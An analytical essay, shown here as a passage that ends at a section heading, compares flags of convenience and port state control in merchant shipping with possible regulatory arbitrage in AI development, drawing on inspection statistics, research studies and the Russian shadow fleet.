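# Regulatory Arbitrage in AI Development and Flags of Convenience in Shipping

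## What a flag of convenience is, and how it is compared with AI

Regulatory arbitrage means choosing the legal home of an activity so that lighter rules apply to it, while the activity stays much the same. Merchant shipping is the textbook case. A shipowner in Athens or Hamburg can register a ship in Liberia or Panama, and that country's law then governs the ship wherever it sails. Critics call such a flag a flag of convenience. Writers on artificial intelligence have borrowed the phrase to ask whether AI developers could similarly place the company, its computers or the model under a government that imposes few requirements, while still serving customers everywhere else.

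### Why a ship has a nationality

Merchant ships spend much of their time on the high seas, which belong to no country. International law therefore requires every merchant ship to have a nationality, which it gets by registering with a country, known as its flag state. The flag state's law applies on board, and courts look to that law in maritime lawsuits involving the ship. The flag state must regularly inspect the ship, certify its equipment and crew, and issue the safety and pollution documents it needs to trade normally.

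Traditional ship registers are closed, meaning they typically require national owners, at least some citizens in the crew, and sometimes a domestically built hull. An open registry drops most or all of these requirements. It accepts foreign owners, often online and with few questions, and in some cases a private company runs it under contract to the government whose flag the ships fly. The owner, management firm, crew and governing law, which used to be in one country, can then come from four different ones, and the ship may never visit the country whose law applies to it.

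Flying a foreign flag can save shipowners a lot of money. In 1999 the American container line SeaLand had 28 of its 63 ships under foreign flags, which saved it up to $3.5 million per ship per year. Much of the attraction is lower taxes and cheaper crews, and some registries also let owners stay anonymous. Some changes of flag have little to do with avoiding rules. Cunard moved its liners to Bermuda's registry in 2011 partly so that its captains could marry couples at sea, which is apparently profitable.

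Liberia, Panama and the other big open registries have signed up to the international treaties that contain most of the important safety and pollution rules. Registries differ more in enforcement than in the rules themselves. The OECD observed in 1996 that owners could avoid internationally agreed rules because some of the bodies meant to check on them (flag states, port authorities, insurers and the classification societies that survey ships' hulls and machinery) were less diligent than others. So a shipowner may choose a flag as much for how its rules are enforced as for the rules themselves.

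Most of the world's shipping capacity now sails under open registries. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026), the statistics page of the United Nations trade body, puts the world fleet at the start of 2026 at 2.5 billion deadweight tons, a measure of how much weight ships can carry. Liberia had 447 million of those tons (about 18 percent), Panama 350 million (about 14 percent) and the Marshall Islands 318 million (about 13 percent). Together the three countries register close to 45 percent of the world's capacity but own very little of that share.

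Greek companies own more tonnage than those of any other country, 397 million tons by UNCTAD's count. Yet only 789 ships fly the Greek flag, compared with about 5,400 for Liberia, according to *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* (2025) by ISL, a German shipping research institute. ISL also found that European owners control about 36 percent of the world fleet and that 16 percent of it sails under European flags.

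### From Panama in 1919 to Paris in 1982

The modern practice began in the United States. Between 1915 and 1922, Congress passed laws to protect American sailors and strengthen the merchant fleet. The best known, the Seamen's Act of 1915, regulated working hours and pay, set minimum standards for food, and required lifeboats, a quota of qualified seamen, and a language shared by officers and crew. Meeting these requirements cost American shipowners money that their foreign competitors did not have to spend.

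In August 1919 the *Belen Quezada* became the first foreign ship to move to the Panamanian register. Its owners used it to run illegal alcohol between Canada and the United States. Other American owners followed, some because they wanted to serve drinks to passengers during Prohibition, others because under the Panamanian flag they could pay sailors on the much lower Japanese wage scale. They stayed after Prohibition ended. Early in the Second World War the US government approved transfers to Panama so that American-owned ships could carry supplies to Britain while the United States remained neutral.

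By the late 1940s Panama was losing some of its appeal. American unions and European shipping interests disliked it, its politics were unsettled, and it had raised its fees and tightened its rules. Edward Stettinius, formerly Franklin Roosevelt's Secretary of State, saw an opportunity and set up a competing register in Liberia in 1948. His company ran it as a joint venture in which a quarter of the revenue went to the Liberian government, a tenth to social programs in the country, and the rest to the company. The Greek shipowner Stavros Niarchos registered the first ship, the *World Peace*, in March 1949. By the end of the 1960s Liberia had overtaken the United Kingdom as the world's largest register.

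That episode is relevant to AI because registries were competing as well as shipowners. After Panama began to ask slightly more of shipowners, a rival registry opened with lower demands. A study with Dalhousie University in Canada, quoted in the *commercial pressure can impact shipboard safety report* from IUMI, the international body of marine insurers, described the result as "a race to the bottom" in which substandard ships have the advantage. The older maritime countries eventually joined in. From 1984, Britain, Norway, France and Germany each opened or adopted a second register with easier terms than the national one, and trade unions still list the French and German ones as flags of convenience.

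Governments tried to stop this through treaties. The 1958 Geneva Convention on the High Seas required a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, and obliged that state to keep real control over how the ship was run, its technical condition and the social conditions on board. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea repeated the requirement in 1982. The requirement was never effective because neither treaty defined the link or penalized its absence. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, ruling on Guinea's seizure of the tanker *Saiga*, held that other states could not use the requirement to challenge the validity of a registration.

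A separate UN convention of 1986 would have given the phrase some meaning by requiring the flag state either to have an economic stake in the ownership of its ships or to have its own nationals among their crews. The convention needs 40 states with a quarter of the world's tonnage to enter into force, and after forty years it still has not done so.

In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker under the Liberian flag, broke up off the coast of Brittany and spilled oil onto French beaches. The French public had no say in how Liberia supervised its tankers. The outcry led fourteen European countries to sign the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control in 1982. They agreed to inspect foreign ships that called at their ports, whatever flag those ships flew, and to detain the ones with serious faults. Owners could still choose their flag, but a lax one was no longer enough to keep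 inspectors off the ship.

Flags were only part of what made shipping dangerous, though. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow called marine transport an "error-inducing" system, meaning that its incentives and lines of authority cause mistakes instead of catching them. As summarized in the National Academies' *A Human Systems Perspective on Marine Navigation and Piloting*, Perrow blamed economic pressure on captains, an authoritarian order on board, the structure of the industry and its insurance, and the difficulty of national and international regulation. *Safety in shipping* (Hetherington, Flin and Mearns, 2006) illustrates the economic pressure with the *Torrey Canyon*, whose captain took a short cut through the Scilly Isles in 1967 to save six hours and catch the tide at Milford Haven, and spilled 100,000 tons of oil. Insurance could make matters worse because,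 as the encyclopedia entry *Normal Accidents* explains, replacing a lost ship might cost an owner less than upgrading it. Flags are part of the regulatory problem, and they also relate to who gets hurt. A mariners' forum thread, *Why Ships Keep Crashing*, relays Perrow's contrast with passenger aviation: airline passengers include members of Congress, and victims of air crashes are easy to identify and can get to court, while victims at sea are mostly low-status and poorly organized, and "Elites do not sail on Liberian tankers". On this account, a stricter flag would have helped, but the *Torrey Canyon*'s captain would still have had a tide to catch.

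### A warning and an invitation

Brian Nussbaum, a security scholar at the University at Albany, made the comparison as a warning. In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023) draws mainly on offshore finance, where a trust in Liechtenstein can own a company in Jersey that controls more companies in the Cayman Islands, all for one oligarch whom no tax authority can reach. AI companies could use similar structures. Nussbaum imagines a firm that wants to flood a neighboring country's election with machine-written misinformation, which is illegal in the firm's home country. A holding company in Bermuda could license the model from a firm in Ireland, buy training data from a country with weak privacy law, lease a data center in Brazil and send the profits to Guernsey. Each arrangement might be legal in the country where it takes place, and no single regulator would see all of them.

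Nussbaum uses ships as a supporting argument in the essay. Ships are huge physical objects that anyone can track, yet their owners have built a worldwide system for escaping rules. Nussbaum reasons that AI systems, which have no physical bulk, should be even harder to control.

This sounds right at first, but I think it mistakes why ships got away. (No one ever lost sight of them.)

The French authorities knew where Liberian tankers were but had little legal power over them on the high seas, where a ship is, with few exceptions, under the jurisdiction of its flag state alone. AI has no equivalent of the high seas, because a data center is always in some country's territory, and no treaty obliges France to accept Bermudan law as the final authority on a service that people use in France. Whether France could enforce its own law is a separate question, on which Nussbaum's point about hidden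 ownership and intangible assets is a strong one.

Nussbaum also concedes that in 2023 the most capable systems were large, expensive and in the hands of big firms with a lot to lose, but worried about what would happen as models became smaller and spread to less constrained organizations. The one actual case in the essay, OpenAI's temporary withdrawal of ChatGPT from Italy, shows a company leaving a market over a regulatory question, not moving its legal home while continuing to sell. For remedies, Nussbaum looks to the fight against money laundering: large technology firms that police their own customers as banks do, cross-border task forces, journalists and whistleblowers. Nussbaum admits that these may not work very well.

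A July 2025 essay in The Daily Economy, also carried by the free-market website Human Progress, instead welcomes "flags of convenience" for AI as a form of competition between governments. It argues that governments would regulate better if developers could leave, just as a McDonald's serves its customers better because there is a Burger King across the street. It names four places that already try to attract developers. Singapore has low taxes, good infrastructure and research grants; Estonia has online incorporation and no tax on reinvested profits; the United Arab Emirates has free zones and corporate tax of at most nine percent; El Salvador charges technology companies no tax on income, capital gains or imports.

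The essay uses shipping to warn Washington that American AI could decline if the government tried to license it. According to its figures, the United States registered half of the world's shipping capacity in the 1950s and registers 0.57 percent today. The 1950s baseline somewhat exaggerates the decline, because wartime shipbuilding had left the country with an abnormally large fleet. Still, the long decline is real, and costly rules for American-flagged ships contributed to it.

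The essay could have said more in favor of open registries. They allowed shipowners to hire from poorer countries, which now supply most of the world's seafarers, and the head of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, credited them with this in 2010. Fees from Liberia's registry have at times made up most of the government's revenue.

But the four havens mostly offer low taxes and quick paperwork. Estonia belongs to the European Union, so a developer that incorporates there gets the tax treatment but is also subject to the EU's AI rules. The restaurant comparison has a more basic problem. A diner who dislikes the burgers can eat elsewhere, but the people of Brittany were not customers of the Liberian registry and could not switch to another one. Competition between governments can serve developers well and still leave out the people who are harmed when something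 goes wrong, which is roughly what Perrow found in shipping.

### The company, the data center and the weights

At least three different things could move when "AI" moves, and they do not have to move together. Both essays treat AI as one object, like a ship.

An AI developer can change its legal seat largely through filings and fees, which makes this the closest equivalent to changing a ship's flag. Moving its staff is much harder. Registering a holding company in Bermuda does not relocate a few hundred researchers with mortgages and children in school, and as long as they work in California, Californian and American authorities can reach them.

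The data center is the building full of chips that train the model or run it for users. Of the three, it is most like a ship, because it is large, expensive and easy to find, but it cannot move. It stays under the law of the place where it was built, and it needs a great deal of electricity there. A developer can build the next one elsewhere, or rent computing capacity abroad without moving anything else, as in Nussbaum's example of the leased data center in Brazil.

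A model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, are stored as a file. Someone can copy that file to another country in hours while the original stays where it was, which is impossible with a ship. If the developer publishes the weights, as developers of open-weight models do, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and there may be no single operator for a regulator to address.

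A rule may attach to any of these, and moving one of them avoids only the rules attached to it. A company that moves its legal seat but leaves its data center in place still has to follow the local rules on data centers. No move helps against a rule that applies wherever the product is sold.

Port inspection applies to that last kind of rule. A ship has to call at a port to unload its cargo and earn money, and while it is there a local official can board it, inspect the lifeboats and refuse to let it leave. A customer in Lyon, by contrast, can pay to use an AI model while the company, the chips and the weights are all elsewhere. The question is whether AI has an equivalent of the port call, some point at which a developer must come within a government's reach to be paid.

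## What ship inspection records show about port state control

Port inspection of this kind, called port state control, is a second line of defense against ships whose owners and flag states have both failed to apply the international rules. The organization that grew out of the 1982 Paris agreement, known as the Paris MoU (memorandum of understanding), has 27 active members, including Canada and Bulgaria. According to a Paris MoU press release (2026), anyone can look up its inspection results online. These results make it possible to assess how well the system works, which matters to anyone who wants to copy it for AI.

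Inspectors in Rotterdam check a Liberian ship against international treaties on ship safety, pollution, crew training and working conditions, not against Dutch law. Most of these treaties require port states to treat ships from non-signatory countries no better than those from signatories, so a flag state cannot shield its ships by declining to sign. No treaty sets comparable technical standards for AI, so the AI equivalent of a port inspector would for now have to enforce domestic law.

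### From a risk score to a ban

Port state control starts before anyone boards a ship, with a risk profile for each ship in THETIS, a database that the European Maritime Safety Agency hosts. According to the Paris MoU's *Ship Risk Profile* page, the system recalculates these profiles every night. A bad inspection of one ship can therefore change the rating of another ship under the same management company by the next morning.

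The Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile* page lists the factors that add points to a ship's risk score, and five points make a ship high-risk. A tanker, gas carrier, bulk carrier or passenger ship starts with two points, and a ship more than 12 years old gets another. A management company with a poor record adds two points, and two or more detentions in the past three years add one. A poor "recognized organization", the classification society or similar body that surveys the ship on the flag state's behalf, also adds one. A flag on the black list adds one or two points, depending on how bad its record is.

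A 15-year-old bulk carrier with no recent detentions and a competent manager has three points for its type and age. Under the flag of Cameroon, which is near the bottom of the black list, it gets two more and becomes a high-risk ship, due for inspection every five to six months. If the owner moves it to the Liberian register, it drops back to three points and a standard interval of ten to twelve months, even though the ship itself has not changed.

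Inspectors check ships rated low-risk only once every two to three years, but the rating is hard to get. The ship's flag must be on the white list and have been audited by the International Maritime Organization (IMO). The ship's manager and recognized organization must both have top ratings, and inspectors must have found no more than five faults in each inspection over the past three years.

The points also reflect how much damage an accident could do. In 2025, 1.4% of inspections of gas carriers ended in detention, compared with 6.8% for general cargo ships. Yet a gas carrier gets two points for its type and a general cargo ship gets none, presumably because a fire on a gas carrier could do much more damage to the port.

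When a ship arrives, its profile and the date of its last inspection determine whether the port state can or must inspect it. Under the Paris MoU's *Selection scheme*, the port state must inspect a ship whose time window has closed, and may inspect one still within it. Some events, such as a suspension by the ship's classification society, trigger an extra inspection regardless of the date. Before 2011, each member country aimed to inspect a quarter of the ships that called at its ports. UK P&I Club's *New Inspection Regime* (2010), a notice from a ship insurer, describes the switch to a shared target, under which the members together try to inspect every ship that visits the region.

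Inspectors record each fault they find as a deficiency. *Port State Control*, the Paris MoU's annual report for 2025, counts 16,474 inspections that year, of which 9,879 (60%) found at least one deficiency. Many deficiencies were mundane, including 1,609 problems with fire doors and similar openings, 664 with crew members' employment agreements and 654 with engine room cleanliness.

If the faults are serious enough, the inspector can detain the ship until the owner has repaired them. Inspectors did this 688 times in 2025, or in 4.18% of inspections, and found about seven detainable faults per detained ship. A detained ship earns nothing, so the owner has a strong reason to make the repairs quickly.

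The last step is a ban from the region's ports. Members banned 19 ships in 2025 and 45 from 2023 through 2025. Of those 45 bans, 33 were for repeated detentions, 11 were for never arriving at a repair yard after getting permission to sail there, and one was for leaving port while under detention.

The Paris MoU's chairman and secretary-general are worried about the detention rate, which they describe as significantly higher than before the pandemic. It is higher than the 2.99% recorded in 2019, but it was about 3.9% in 2016 and 2017, so the recent figures look as much like a return to an earlier level as a new decline in standards.

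Freight rates may be part of the explanation. *Economic Cycles and Regulatory Compliance* (Kokosalakis, Merika and Syriopoulos, 2026) compared monthly detention ratios in the Paris and Tokyo regions with freight rates from 2010 to 2021, and found detentions rose when rates were high. When rates are high enough for any ship to make money, owners have reason to keep old ships in service and put off maintenance. The study uses regional totals, so it cannot show what individual owners did, as the paper acknowledges. The finding still fits Perrow's view that economic pressure causes much of the danger at sea, whatever the flag.

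### How a flag gets onto the white list

Each year the Paris MoU sorts flags into white, grey and black lists by their detentions over the past three years. The current lists, based on 2023 to 2025, have 40 white flags, 19 grey and 10 black. The Paris MoU has used them in its risk profiles since July 2026. The numbers have barely changed in a decade. Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Approves New Performance Lists* (2015) reported 43 white, 19 grey and 10 black flags for 2014.

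The method is a standard statistical test. It starts from a yardstick of 7%, a detention rate that the Paris MoU committee has chosen as acceptable. A flag with N inspections would then have about 0.07N detentions. Some flags will have more or fewer by luck, so the formula leaves a margin on either side:

limits = 0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93))

The square root measures how much the count would vary by chance. Multiplying it by 1.645 leaves roughly a 5% chance that a flag whose true rate is exactly 7% lands on the black list. The 0.5 is a small correction because detentions come in whole numbers. A flag with more detentions than the upper limit is black, one with fewer than the lower limit is white, and anything in between is grey. Flags with fewer than 30 inspections are not listed.

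Liberia had 6,319 inspections, so the yardstick gives 442 expected detentions, with a margin of about 34. The limits are therefore 476 and 408. Liberia had 276 detentions, well below the lower limit, so it is on the white list. Cameroon had 44 detentions in 138 inspections. Its upper limit is 15, so it is on the black list, and it would stay there even if the yardstick were 25%.

| Flag | Inspections 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | White below | Black above | List |
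|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | 331 | 392 | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | 408 | 476 | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | 369 | 433 | White |
| South Korea | 219 | 9 | 4.1% | 9 | 22 | Grey |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | 4 | 15 | Black |

The three biggest open registries, the classic flags of convenience, are all on the white list. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' association, similarly found at most one possible weakness, out of 19 criteria, in each of the five largest open registers. The chamber's assessment is less independent than it looks, because its criteria include port inspection results and its members are the registries' customers.

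White is a modest standard, though. Across the Paris region, 4.0% of inspections between 2023 and 2025 ended in detention, well below the 7% yardstick, so a large flag such as Panama can do clearly worse than average and still be white. Small flags find it harder to qualify because the margin for chance is wide when there are few inspections. South Korea is grey even though its detention rate is lower than Panama's and Liberia's.

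The detention rate used in the formula matters a lot for the big registries. If the formula used the actual average of 4.0% instead of 7%, the Marshall Islands would still be white. Liberia would be grey, only a few detentions short of black. Panama would be black, with 338 detentions against an upper limit of about 255.

The Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation* announces that, from 6 July 2027, the Paris MoU will judge recognized organizations against the overall average detention rate, consistent with its treatment of flags. Only those that do better than average will be placed in the top category. Among flags, the Marshall Islands would pass that test on the 2023 to 2025 figures, but Liberia and Panama would not.

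This does not prove that Panama supervises its ships badly. The formula counts inspections and detentions without adjusting for the age or type of ship, so a registry with many old general cargo ships will look worse than one with new container ships. It also counts high-risk ships more often, because inspectors board them about twice a year and low-risk ships only every two or three years.

The black list does identify flags whose ships are detained unusually often. Its ten flags accounted for about 5% of inspections but 20% of detentions between 2023 and 2025. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together accounted for 35% of inspections and 39% of detentions, which is roughly in proportion to their size.

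The lists also give a registry a commercial reason to be selective about the owners it accepts. If it falls onto the black list, even its well-kept ships get extra points, and their owners can move to a rival registry. This explanation is plausible, and it would help explain why the big open registries score tolerably well. It does not explain the registries at the bottom, which seem to get their business from owners whom other registries turn away.

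### Do inspections make ships safer?

The obvious way to test port state control is to check whether a ship is in better condition at its next inspection. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, did this with 4,080 records from the Swedish Maritime Administration for 1996 to 2001. Among 874 repeat inspections, they found that the number of deficiencies fell by 63% from one inspection to the next.

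Inspections probably caused some of this large drop, since owners have to repair the faults that inspectors find. But the study has no comparison group of similar uninspected ships, and there are two reasons to expect a drop even if inspections had no effect.

The 874 repeats are unlikely to be a fair sample of ships in Swedish ports, because inspectors pick ships they expect to be in poor condition and reinspect ships that do badly sooner. Some of the worst ships may also have been scrapped or have stopped calling at Sweden before a second inspection.

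The other is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. In a made-up fleet where inspectors find three faults on average on every ship, the number will still vary from visit to visit with the inspector and the time available. Ships that happened to have eight faults on one visit will average about three on the next, a fall of 63% without any repairs. The real Swedish ships surely differed from one another, so chance would explain less of the fall than in this made-up fleet, though it is hard to say how much less.

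*Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections* (Mejia, Cariou and Wolff, 2010), a later study by the same three researchers, is less encouraging. It used 42,071 inspections from the Indian Ocean region between 2002 and 2009 and found that the same kinds of fault often came back. A ship with a fire safety deficiency at one inspection was about 17 percentage points more likely to have one at the next than a similar ship that had none. The difference was 16 points for hull and stability faults, and only 6 for missing or invalid certificates.

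Owners may fix only what is cheap to fix. A new certificate costs much less than new steel, and the pattern of recurring faults was stronger on ships over 25 years old, where the researchers think repairs cost more. But badly run ships may also keep developing the same faults even when each one is repaired, and the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Reducing faults on ships is only a means of reducing accidents. In *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections*, Knapp and Franses (2007) combined 183,819 inspections from several regions with three sources of accident data over six years. They used logistic regression, a method for estimating how the probability of an event changes with other factors, to test whether inspections made accidents less likely. They could measure an effect for very serious casualties, a category that covers the loss of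 a ship, deaths and severe pollution, but not for serious or less serious ones.

If inspectors choose the riskiest ships, selection would instead hide some of the benefit of inspection, because those ships should have more accidents than others. The measured effect on very serious casualties may therefore be too small. The lack of a measurable effect on lesser accidents is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a minor engine fire is easier to leave out of the records than a sinking.

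A port authority could learn much more by choosing some ships at random for an extra inspection and following them for a few years. Serious accidents are rare, so the authority would need a very large number of ships.

Another useful test would be to compare how many ships each flag lost per year before and after port inspections began in 1982, but none of these studies does that. The Swedish records start only in 1996 and the Indian Ocean ones in 2002. Mejia and colleagues credit port state control with a major role in the general decline in accidents, but they present this as a widely held view and note that few studies have tried to measure it. Changes in ships, navigation equipment and crew training over the same decades could also have contributed to the decline.

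### Changing flags after a bad record

If a ship's flag affects how often it is inspected, owners of bad ships have a reason to change flags, a practice the industry calls flag-hopping. Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control inspections influence flag- and class-hopping phenomena in shipping*, followed 7,500 ships through six years of inspection records. They modeled changes of flag and classification society together because both feed into a ship's risk score. Ships in relatively poor condition were more likely to make either change, as were ships that had changed before.

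The study shows a correlation between poor condition and flag changes. This is the closest the shipping records come to direct evidence of regulatory arbitrage in response to inspection, since owners trying to avoid inspectors would produce this pattern. Ordinary second-hand sales could also produce it, because owners often sell ships that are wearing out, and a new owner may register the ship elsewhere for tax or convenience.

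A ship can only partly escape attention by changing flags. Its IMO number stays with it for life, so its detentions follow it to the new flag, and a management company's bad record can add as many points as the worst flag. The bulk carrier that moved from Cameroon to Liberia cut its risk score by two points, but if it had also had two recent detentions and a bad manager, it would still have had six points and been a high-risk ship. Designers of AI rules could fairly easily do something similar by tying records to the model and the people who run it, because those records are harder to shed than ones tied to the place of incorporation.

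### The ships that inspectors miss

More recently, Knapp and van de Velden (2024) examined whether inspectors target the right ships in *Predicting inspection outcomes and evaluating port state control targeting using random forests*, using records of 790,000 inspections worldwide from 2013 to 2021 and 50,000 incidents. Of the ships that had a serious or very serious incident in 2020 or 2021, more than 70% had not been inspected that year, and only 2.5% had been detained.

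The 70% figure shows that inspections miss most accidents, but it is weaker evidence that inspectors choose the wrong ships. The data contain about 88,000 inspections a year and 132,000 different ships, and inspectors board some ships several times a year. A large share of all ships, including safe ones, therefore go without an inspection in any given year, as the best-rated ships in the Paris region are supposed to. The pandemic also kept inspectors ashore, and inspections in the Paris region fell from 17,918 in 2019 to 13,169 in 2020. A ship inspected in December that ran aground in January would count as a miss.

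Heij and Knapp, in *Shipping inspections, detentions, and incidents*, found almost no correlation between a ship's probability of detention and its probability of a serious incident. If so, a system that uses past detentions to choose which ships to inspect will mostly find more ships to detain, rather than the ships likely to have serious incidents.

Insurers have found a much closer link. TradeWinds, a shipping newspaper, cites a 2018 study by Nordic marine insurers of ships under 10,000 gross tons (a measure of a ship's volume). Ships detained in the previous three years were seven to nine times more likely to become total losses. The two findings are compatible because a large, modern container ship can pass every inspection and still have a serious collision, while a small, rusty cargo ship is both easy to detain and liable to sink. Detention seems to be a good warning sign that a small,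 run-down ship will sink, but a poor one that a large, modern ship will collide. Some ships in the insurers' study still sank after being detained, so inspectors had identified them as dangerous but detention had not made them safe.

Flags are a weaker warning sign. Sabine Knapp told TradeWinds that "flags are not really important in predicting future risks." The best predictors in the 2024 study were the ship's size and age, the number of deficiencies in the past year, and how long the owner and the safety management company had existed. In *Exploration of machine learning algorithms for maritime risk applications*, Knapp and van de Velden (2021) had found that ownership, management, size and age mattered most for accidents, and that inspecting the riskiest tenth of ships on this basis would beat random selection by a factor of 2.7 to 4.9.

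Flags may have mattered more in the past, because port inspection itself may have narrowed the gap between them by making the big registries worry about their place on the lists. Today, a regulator would still learn more from who owns and runs a ship than from where it is registered, and I see no reason to expect AI companies to be different.

Detention figures also depend on who inspects the ships. *The Econometrics of Maritime Safety* (Knapp, 2007) found that regional differences in the chance of detention came mainly from the port states and how they treated deficiencies, not necessarily from the ships' age, flag or owner. In 2023, according to TradeWinds, more than 4% of inspections in the Asia-Pacific ended in detention, compared with 0.61% in Latin America, a gap that ship quality alone seems unlikely to explain.

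When inspection is uneven, owners can move their ships to regions where it is weaker. Knapp warned that some of the riskiest ships end up in the Indian Ocean because stricter regions such as Europe and the United States force them out. The records that Mejia and colleagues used are consistent with this, since the detention rate in the Indian Ocean rose from 5.6% in 2002 to 10.0% in 2008. But more than half of those inspections took place in Australia, and the rate could equally have risen because inspectors were getting stricter.

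## Ships that stay out of reach of port inspectors

An owner who wants to avoid strict inspectors can keep the ship out of their ports. A tanker can load crude oil at a Russian port on the Baltic, pass through the Danish straits and the English Channel, and unload in India without mooring anywhere Paris MoU inspectors work. Russia is still formally a member of the Paris MoU, but the organization suspended it in May 2022.

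In the annual report for 2025, the chairman and secretary-general of the Paris MoU warned about ships operating "outside legitimate oversight". These ships may be substandard, but they cross members' coastal waters without calling at a port, so the normal inspection system never applies to them. Inspectors can act on a ship's risk score only after the ship arrives, however bad the score is. The *Amoco Cadiz*, which ran aground off Brittany in 1978, was by contrast bound for Rotterdam, where inspectors could have boarded it under the system that was set up later.

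### The shadow fleet and false flags

Many of the ships that worry European governments belong to the "shadow fleet", aging tankers that carry oil for sanctioned countries, with hidden owners and no Western insurance. The maritime data company Windward put this fleet at more than 2,100 vessels in early 2026, according to Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration*.

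Even the operators of these ships want a valid flag, because, as the security research institute ISS Africa notes, it limits other countries' power to board or detain the ships on the high seas. A stateless ship has much less protection. Under Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship may board a vessel if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the vessel is stateless.

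Some owners who cannot get a real registration use a false flag, one that the named country never granted. Fraudsters sell fake registration certificates through convincing websites that imitate a maritime authority. *IMO Counts 529 Vessels Flying False Flags* (Joshua, 2026) describes a fake registry for landlocked Malawi and 17 ships that claimed the flag of Botswana, which is also landlocked and has no ship registry. Tonga closed its international registry in 2002, but 13 tankers claimed to be on it.

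The IMO listed 529 such vessels when its Legal Committee met in April 2026. By 25 November the number had risen 11 percent to 587, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026).

Part of that increase could come from better detection. IMO's *Legal Committee work on fraudulent registration of ships* explains that the database lists a ship as falsely flagged once the named country confirms that the ship is not legally on its register, and that the entry changes when the ship joins a new register. The total therefore depends on how carefully governments check. Almost 40 have reported misuse of their flags, and some have corrected their figures. Benin, for example, first reported 33 ships and later cut the figure to 13.

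### From the Comoros to the Russian registry

*Russian flag refuge*, a September 2026 briefing from the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), gives the most detailed account of how these ships responded to European pressure. CREA is a think tank that tracks Russia's fuel exports.

Shadow tankers in the Russian trade used to rely on ordinary open registries. Then the EU, Britain and the United States pressed those registries to drop ships under sanctions. Barbados and Palau removed all of theirs, and Panama cut the number on its registry by almost two-thirds. The EU and Britain also sanctioned Intershipping Services, the private company that runs the Comoros registry, and the number of shadow vessels registered there collapsed within months. Gambia removed 72 ships after finding forged certificates.

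Many of the ships began flying false flags, which gave European navies legal grounds to board them. Authorities boarded and detained 13 tankers in European or British coastal waters in the first half of 2026, according to *CREA*, an article on the briefing in the trade magazine The Maritime Executive. CREA counted 101 falsely flagged shadow vessels in October 2025 and 45 at the end of June 2026.

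But many of the ships had found a better flag. Between January 2025 and June 2026, 107 vessels joined the Russian registry, which grew from 280 to 382. Of these, 93 were already under sanctions, and 72 delivered €7.5 billion worth of Russian fuel, before or after joining. About 60 had flown at least one false flag between coming under sanctions and joining. The false-flag count fell by a similar number, 56, though the two figures cover different periods and may not involve the same ships.

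For example, French forces intercepted the tanker *Boracay* off Saint-Nazaire in September 2025, and a court sentenced its captain in absentia to a year in prison. The ship was out of service for two months. In January it reappeared as the *Phoenix*, under the Russian flag.

CREA credits the detentions with the fall in false flags, and the timing fits. But the registries were also expelling ships over the same period, and The Insider's *More than 100 "shadow fleet" oil tankers have switched* (2026) points out that the busiest month for transfers to Russia, December 2025, coincided with a US campaign. The counts cannot show how much each of these contributed.

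By June 2026 only three ships a month were joining the Russian registry. From the beginning of July to early October, 86 shadow-fleet ships moved to it, the fastest pace so far, according to Lloyd's List Intelligence figures in FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026). The Maritime Executive had taken the June figure as a sign that the surge had largely subsided, mainly because of a draft Russian decree to cap the age of ships on the register. In mid-June, shortly before registrations rose, the British navy seized the tanker *Smyrtos* in the English Channel on suspicion of flying a false Cameroonian flag. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Evolves Amid Sanctions* (2026) cites Windward's finding that no falsely flagged tanker had loaded Russian oil in the two months to early September.

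Some ships in the shadow fleet still flew false flags. On 13 November, EU forces boarded the tanker *Midag* in the Mediterranean, confirmed that its flag was false, and then let it continue its voyage, according to The Insider's *EU forces board Russian "shadow fleet" tanker* (2026).

CREA's count fell by more than half while the IMO's list grew, because CREA counts only shadow vessels in the Russian trade, while the IMO lists ships of every kind worldwide, including container ships and small craft. CREA's peak of 101 was only about a fifth of the IMO's April total. A ship that stops carrying Russian fuel drops out of CREA's count but can stay on the IMO's list under the same false flag. Windward's count of falsely flagged tankers in all trades barely changed, from 285 at the end of 2025 to 290 at the end of March 2026. Europe therefore seems to have driven false flags out of much of the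 Russian trade without making them rarer worldwide.

The Russian flag is much harder for Western governments to act against than the Comorian one, whose registry they could pressure by sanctioning one company. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026) reports that Russia depends on the oil revenue to finance its war and that its warships have begun to escort tankers through European waters. A ship that is really on the Russian register is also no longer stateless, so European navies can no longer board it on that ground.

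The new flag does not make the ships safer either. In March 2026 the Russian-flagged gas carrier *Arctic Metagaz* exploded in the Mediterranean with 60,000 tonnes of liquefied gas on board and drifted for more than a month. Russia sent no salvage operation and left Libya, Malta and Italy to deal with the ship.

Pressure on weak flags can therefore push ships toward a powerful state that will protect them, though it does not always do so. Russian-flagged ships delivered 36 percent of the shadow fleet's Russian oil in September 2026, more than any other flag's ships, but ships under other flags still delivered almost two-thirds. In November, Equatorial Guinea overtook Oman as the fleet's third-largest flag, according to KSE Institute's *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026). Russia protects these tankers because it needs what they carry, and most shipowners could not expect protection for that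 reason.

This suggests that the hardest AI haven to deal with may be a major power that considers its developers strategically important, rather than a small country that sells cheap incorporation. Small countries usually have more to lose if their trading partners cut them off.

### A port treaty for fishing boats

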